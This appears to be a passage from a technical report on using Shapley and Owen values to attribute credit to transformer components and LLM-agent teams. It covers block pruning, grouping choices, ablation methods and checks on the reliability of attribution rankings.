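| Qwen3 0.6B | 42,778 | 115,760 | 27,076 | 18,810 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,077 | 2,389 | 1,351 | 1,303 |

Splitting the blocks worsened the removal-based ranking and improved the pruning-aware ranking in all five models, although the improvement for Llama 2 7B was negligible.

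The totals exaggerate some of these differences because they include the last steps, where the model is already broken and perplexity can reach the thousands. But the pattern for Llama 3.2 1B also holds over the first three quarters of the curve, where splitting raised the area from 600 to 2,247 with removal-based values and lowered it from 507 to 303 with pruning-aware values.

The order of pruning suggests why. In Llama 3.2 1B, the removal-based ranking puts ten attention sublayers before any MLP, starting with the one in block 2 (counting from zero). The pruning-aware ranking puts the attention sublayers of blocks 1 to 6 last. After the first eighth of the model's weights are pruned, perplexity is 59.89 with the removal-based ranking and 13.72 with the pruning-aware one. The model seems to work without some of these attention sublayers but not with the distorted output they produce after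 magnitude pruning. Splitting the blocks lets the pruning-aware ranking protect these attention sublayers without also protecting the much larger MLPs in the same blocks.

Splitting made little difference with Wanda, which also accounts for how strongly each weight's input is activated. The total area for the matching pruning-aware values rose by 2% to 4% in four models and fell by 5% in Qwen3 0.6B.

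Marini concludes that splitting blocks brings no substantial advantage beyond a finer choice of how much to prune, and that it can noticeably harm the removal-based method. This is fair for Wanda but too pessimistic for magnitude pruning, where the area for Llama 3.2 1B fell by half. Marini identifies Llama 2 7B as a model for which splitting gives slightly worse results. This may be because the Wanda-based ranking of whole blocks prunes block 0 almost immediately, with little damage, while the split ranking prunes only that block's attention sublayer early and keeps its MLP until much later.

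The split values also show differences within a block that may not be reflected in its rank. In Llama 2 7B, block 0 has the highest removal-based value of all the blocks, but its two sublayers rank only second and fourth. In blocks 1, 2 and 31, the MLP has a high value and the attention sublayer has a low one.

#### The weights

Although the coalitions match Owen's, the weights don't. Since Sun and colleagues hadn't stated theirs, Marini tried two formulas and kept the one that worked better for each kind of value. Both use the total number of blocks in the model, 32 for Llama 2 7B, where a game played inside a five-block window would use 5. For whole blocks, this is how the weight is distributed over coalitions with different numbers of intact neighbours in the window, as a percentage of each formula's total:

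| Intact neighbours | Shapley weights for five blocks | Marini, removal-based | Marini, pruning-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 87.5% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 20% | 11.3% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.08% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.003% | 87.5% |

A removal-based value therefore mostly measures what a block adds when all four of its neighbours are missing, while a pruning-aware value mostly measures the damage from pruning one block in an otherwise intact model. The latter is close to the old method of ablating one component at a time. The two values differ in both their weights and how they treat absent blocks, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributes to the pruning-aware method's advantage.

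The thesis uses the same symbol for the weight in the split version but doesn't explain how to count a block's two sublayers. Marini also didn't check the split values against estimates from random orders, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

Correcting the weights wouldn't require any new runs of the model. Let $a$ and $f$ be the attention and MLP sublayers of the block being measured, and let $R$ be the set of intact neighbours. The 64 scores from one window are enough to calculate

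$$\mathrm{Ow}_a = \sum_R \frac{|R|!\,(4-|R|)!}{5!} \cdot \tfrac12 \Bigl( \bigl[v(R \cup a) - v(R)\bigr] + \bigl[v(R \cup a \cup f) - v(R \cup f)\bigr] \Bigr)$$

and the same for $f$. The two results are the sublayers' Owen values in a game where only the five blocks in the window are players, and they add up to the block's own Shapley value in that game. Values from different windows still wouldn't add up to the score of the whole model, because each window is a different game.

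## Checking whether a grouped attribution can be relied on

A researcher can calculate a table of Owen values correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. Suppose a report covers four attention heads. The score is 3 if C and at least one of A and B are intact, and D adds another 0.6 whatever else is intact. The report groups the heads by block:

| Head | Block | Owen value |
|---|---|---|
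| A | 9 | 0.75 |
| C | 9 | 2.25 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 0.6 |

The report concludes that most of the credit belongs to block 9, that A is the second most important head, and that B contributes nothing. Only the conclusion about block 9 passes the checks below.

### Arithmetic

The report passes because the credits for the heads in block 9 sum to 3, those for the heads in block 10 sum to 0.6, and the two totals sum to the full score of 3.6.

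When Owen values are estimated by sampling nested orders, the credits automatically add up to the full score, so a correct sum is weak evidence that they are reliable. A more informative check compares the sum of the heads' values in each block with a block total calculated separately, from runs that ablate or restore whole blocks. If the two differ by more than the sampling error, the researcher has probably ablated blocks and heads in different ways.

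The code should also be tested with all players in one group and with each player in its own group. In both cases it must return the flat Shapley values, as *Dimensions of Power* (2026) notes. A program that ignores the grouping would pass both tests, but it would fail on the three-head game with A and C grouped, where the correct values are 1/4 for A, 0 for B and 3/4 for C.

### Sampling error

Heads next to each other in a ranking often have values too close to separate. If each head's value has a standard error of 0.025 and the errors are unrelated, the difference between two heads has a standard error of about 0.035, so heads less than 0.07 apart are effectively tied. To allow for correlated errors, the researcher can subtract one head's contribution from the other's within each sampled order and calculate the standard error of those differences.

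The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, so some tied heads will still appear to differ. Reporting a few tiers makes more sense than reporting 144 ranks. A ranking fails this check if the heads that the report discusses change places under a new sample of orders.

Running every coalition removes the error that comes from sampling orders, but not the noise in the scores. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) treated each member of a small team of language-model agents as a player and ran every combination. When they repeated the runs on a Minecraft crafting benchmark, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.76 to 0.86.

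A network with fixed weights gives the same score every time on the same prompts, but different prompts would change the score. If the score is an average over prompts, the researcher can calculate each head's value on each prompt and use the spread to estimate the error that comes from the choice of prompts.

### Regrouping

The next check is to recompute the values under other reasonable groupings. For the four heads, these are all the relevant ones:

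| Grouping | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By block: AC, BD | 0.75 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.6 |
| By sublayer type: all four are attention heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| By function: AB, C, D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Random pairs: AB, CD | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Random pairs: AD, BC | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.6 |
| **Range** | **0 to 0.75** | **0 to 0.75** | **1.5 to 2.25** | **0.6** |

C ranks first in every row, and D always gets 0.6. A and B do the same job, but the report ranked A second and B last only because A shares a block with C. The report should instead give each head's range. Those ranges would support the conclusion that C matters most, but not that A matters more than B or D.

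Recomputing a head's Owen value under random groupings with the same group sizes shows how much of its credit depends on which other heads share its group. The average over every way to assign the heads to the groups must equal the head's flat Shapley value, because this averaging restores the symmetry between heads, as it does with shuffled binary trees. For example, the three ways to form pairs give A an average of (0.75 + 0.75 + 0)/3 = 0.5, which is its flat value. If a head's value under the block grouping is far outside the usual spread of its values under random groupings, its neighbours in the block are affecting its credit in an unusual way.

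When groups differ in size, the researcher should also try random groupings that keep the group containing the head being checked the same size. For example, if a task needs all five heads and they are grouped as 4 + 1, the head on its own gets 0.5. It gets the same share however the researcher shuffles the other four, so its large share comes entirely from the group sizes. Shuffling all five heads instead gives it an average of 0.2.

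This check can take a lot of computation. Twenty random groupings of 144 heads, with 400 sampled orders each, need about 1.2 million scores. To reduce the computation, one can study only the 12 heads with the largest values, leave the others intact, and store the scores of all 4,096 coalitions of those 12. These scores are enough to compute Owen values for any grouping of the 12 heads. The values can differ from those in the full game, but comparing them across groupings still shows which conclusions depend on the grouping.

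#### Testing the labels of functional groups

A functional grouping needs evidence that its labels are right. Makou and colleagues provide a good test. They took the connections that appeared in their copying circuits for only one range of word frequency and added them to the connections that all the circuits shared. Specialised connections should mainly improve accuracy on words from their own range, but the gain on other words was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on those words, depending on the model.

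They also checked that this test can detect real specialisation by training small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Before calling a group "the rare-word heads", a researcher should likewise test it on common words.

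### A second type of ablation

An attribution fails the next check if switching the ablation method, for example from mean ablation to resampling, changes the sign of an important head's value or moves the leading heads down the ranking. Lu and colleagues found a large change of this kind in a team of agents whose success depended on having an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, but not on the particular language model it used. Removing the orchestrator had a Shapley value of −0.16 to −0.34 on the success rate, while replacing its language model with another had a value between −0.04 and +0.03.

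An apparent disagreement between two ablations can also be an artifact of one of them. Makou and colleagues found some connections for only one range of word frequencies. Under resampling, these connections had a small advantage on words in that range, 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. The advantage almost disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation, so Makou and colleagues concluded that resampling had probably produced it.

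That conclusion is too strong. Zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, so there was almost no accuracy to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 0.048 to 0.069, larger than under resampling, but the estimates were too noisy to rule out chance. In their second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, Makou and colleagues themselves warn that a result can be significant under one ablation and not under another without the two results disagreeing. The same caution applies here. A researcher should estimate the difference between a head's values under the two ablations, with its own standard error, and check that neither ablation leaves the score near its minimum.

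### Using the ranking

The last check is to ablate the top-ranked components together on prompts that were not used to compute the values. The researcher then does the same with the top components from the flat Shapley ranking and the single-ablation ranking, and with random sets of the same size. The grouped ranking fails if ablating its top components does no more damage than ablating the random sets. If it does no better than the single-ablation ranking, the extra computation did not help for this purpose.

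In the example, the block grouping ranks C and A highest, and ablating both lowers the score by 3. The flat values and single ablations both rank C and D highest, and ablating those two lowers the score by the full 3.6. The reverse test favors the block grouping, because keeping only C and A intact preserves 3 points, while keeping only C and D preserves 0.6. The test should match the intended use, so someone looking for a small set of heads that can do the task needs the reverse test.

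#### Shapley and Owen values for teams of agents

Lu and colleagues compared single-intervention effects, Shapley values, Owen values and Myerson values for the same interventions on teams of agents. Myerson values take into account which agents can communicate. The teams had four or five specialised agents, and two of the four team designs added an orchestrator. The teams worked on Minecraft crafting, office tasks, document research or programming. The interventions included removing an agent, replacing its model, improving its prompt, and asking a language model to predict the effect of removing it. Lu and colleagues computed the values on 100 tasks and tested the rankings on 200 others.

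The Shapley, Owen and Myerson rankings had average rank correlations of 0.76 to 1. Rankings from single interventions had lower correlations with Shapley, from 0.66 to 0.82. Lu and colleagues then applied each intervention to one agent after another, starting with those it was supposed to help most. The success rate averaged over these steps hardly depended on the ranking used, with a median difference of 0.009 between the best and worst rankings.

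So single interventions may well be enough for choosing which agents to change in a small team, and they used between a half and a twelfth as many tokens. But this is a weak test of the Owen value. The only groups were the workers and the orchestrator, so the Owen and Shapley values were necessarily identical in teams without an orchestrator. In one team with an orchestrator, the correlation between them fell to 0.36. The teams also had at most six agents, which leaves little room for rankings to differ.

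The sizes of the shares changed even where the rankings hardly did. Lu and colleagues measured how evenly credit was spread, from 0 if one agent had all of it to 1 if all agents had equal amounts. For removals in the Minecraft team with a central orchestrator, this measure rose from 0.58 with Shapley values to 0.70 with Owen values. This is probably because the workers, taken as one group, are about as indispensable as the orchestrator, so the orchestrator gets a smaller share. C loses credit in the same way when A and B share a group.

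The office team would have been a better test because two of its agents had identical roles. Removing agents one at a time gave most of them almost no credit, and in the two designs without an orchestrator, the resulting scores had rank correlations of only 0.10 and 0.50 with the Shapley values. Grouping the two agents with identical roles would have shown how the Owen value treats real backups.

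An indispensable player can also make the rankings from two methods look more alike than they are. When Lu and colleagues kept such an agent in place and recalculated the Shapley values for the other agents, the correlation between those values and the results of single interventions fell by 0.113 on average. A researcher studying GPT-2 small could run the same check by keeping its first MLP in place.

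#### Components and connections

A test on whole components can't confirm a claim about the connections between them. Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five sets of prompts and measured how well those connections alone copied words. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. When they restored every outgoing connection of the components involved, as many studies do, accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99. In the largest model, accuracy differed by 0.85 between the two tests.

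An Owen calculation with heads as players ablates whole heads, so it resembles the more lenient test. If the top-ranked heads pass that test, the researcher has evidence about which heads matter, but not about which connections between them carry the information. Getting evidence about the connections would require a game with connections as players.

### Objections to grouped attribution

#### Groups of different sizes count as equals

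The Owen value treats groups as equals whatever their size. Weighting them by size lets idle members add to their group's credit, as with the neurons of an MLP sublayer, and can even give the idle members credit of their own. Suppose a task needs heads X and Y, and X shares a group with Z, a dead head that never changes the score. Giving each group a weight equal to its size leads to two possible rules:

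| Rule | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen value | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Size weights, fixed | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Size weights, adjusted | 7/12 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

The fixed version is a case of the values that Levy and McLean (1989) introduced in *Weighted coalition structure values*. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga explain that when part of a group represents the group, it keeps the whole group's weight. X therefore has a weight of 2 even without Z. In the adjusted version, X alone has a weight of 1 and adding Z raises the weight to 2, so Z gets credit for making the group bigger.

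*Weighted Shapley levels values* (Besner, 2017) extends weighted values to nested hierarchies and finds a similar problem, in that weighting groups by size can break the rule that a player who always adds the same amount gets exactly that amount. Equal weights are the better default for networks, together with random groupings to show how much group size matters.

#### Earlier blocks feed later ones

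Scores grouped by block still reflect the order in which a transformer computes, because every coalition's value comes from a real run in which later blocks process whatever the earlier ones produce. Restoring the blocks only in their order of computation would make the credit worse. If a task needs one head in block 3 and another in block 9, the head in block 9 would always complete the pair and get all the credit.

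What the values don't show is the route by which a component affects the output. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measure routes directly. For a path through one neuron per layer, the contribution is

$$C_{i_0,\dots,i_L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L_{i_L}}{\partial A^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1_{i_1}}{\partial A^0_{i_0}} \, \frac{\partial A^0_{i_0}}{\partial \alpha} \, d\alpha$$

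Here $A^l_{i_l}$ is the activation of neuron $i_l$ in layer $l$, and $\alpha$ moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value. The product measures how strongly a change in the input travels along the path. The contributions of all paths through a neuron add up to that neuron's contribution, and the contributions of all neurons in a layer add up to the change in the output.

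In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a neuron that was very active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the answer "3". They traced 16,384 paths from it and found strong positive and negative effects that nearly cancelled. An Owen value for the neuron could hide this cancellation, just as a group's total can hide heads with opposing effects. Liu and colleagues tested path tracing on image networks and a model of the retina, so we don't yet know how useful it is for language models.

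#### Neurons may be the wrong units

A network can spread one feature, such as "this text is in French", over many neurons, and one neuron can take part in many features, so the credit for a single neuron may mean very little. The total credit for its sublayer is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on how the researcher divides the sublayer.

The players can also be features instead of neurons. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, describe how to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If $E$ converts activations $h$ into features and $D$ converts them back, the activations for a coalition $S$ are

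$$R_S(h) = D(M_S E(h))$$

where $M_S$ sets every feature outside $S$ to zero. Features of one MLP sublayer's output fit into the usual hierarchy, but features of the residual stream don't belong to any single block. The conversion also loses some information, so the full coalition may score lower than the original network. Counting the lost part as an extra player solves this.

Building circuits from features instead of heads and MLPs doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Makou and colleagues leave open whether feature circuits would vary just as much between searches.

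#### Credit doesn't explain what a component computes

A head's attribution value doesn't show what the head does. A head with a value of 0.75 could be copying a name, detecting a repetition or correcting another head's mistake. The same head can also carry different signals on different prompts. Makou and colleagues cite evidence that the name movers' internal signals change with the sentence template, although their general role stays the same. Finding out what a head does takes other experiments, such as examining its attention pattern or changing its input.

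Positive credit also doesn't mean that a component is needed. Zheng and Raskutti give an example with three variables in a chain, where the last one already contains everything the other two can contribute to a prediction. The Shapley values are still 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. They use the smallest marginal contribution instead of the average, so any variable that the others can replace gets 0.

This works only if a player that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Attention heads can easily violate that condition. In the three-head game, C adds nothing when A and B are both ablated, so its smallest contribution is 0 even though the task cannot be done without it. Reporting each head's single-ablation effect next to its Owen value is simpler. If a head has a positive Owen value but no single-ablation effect, other components can probably replace it.
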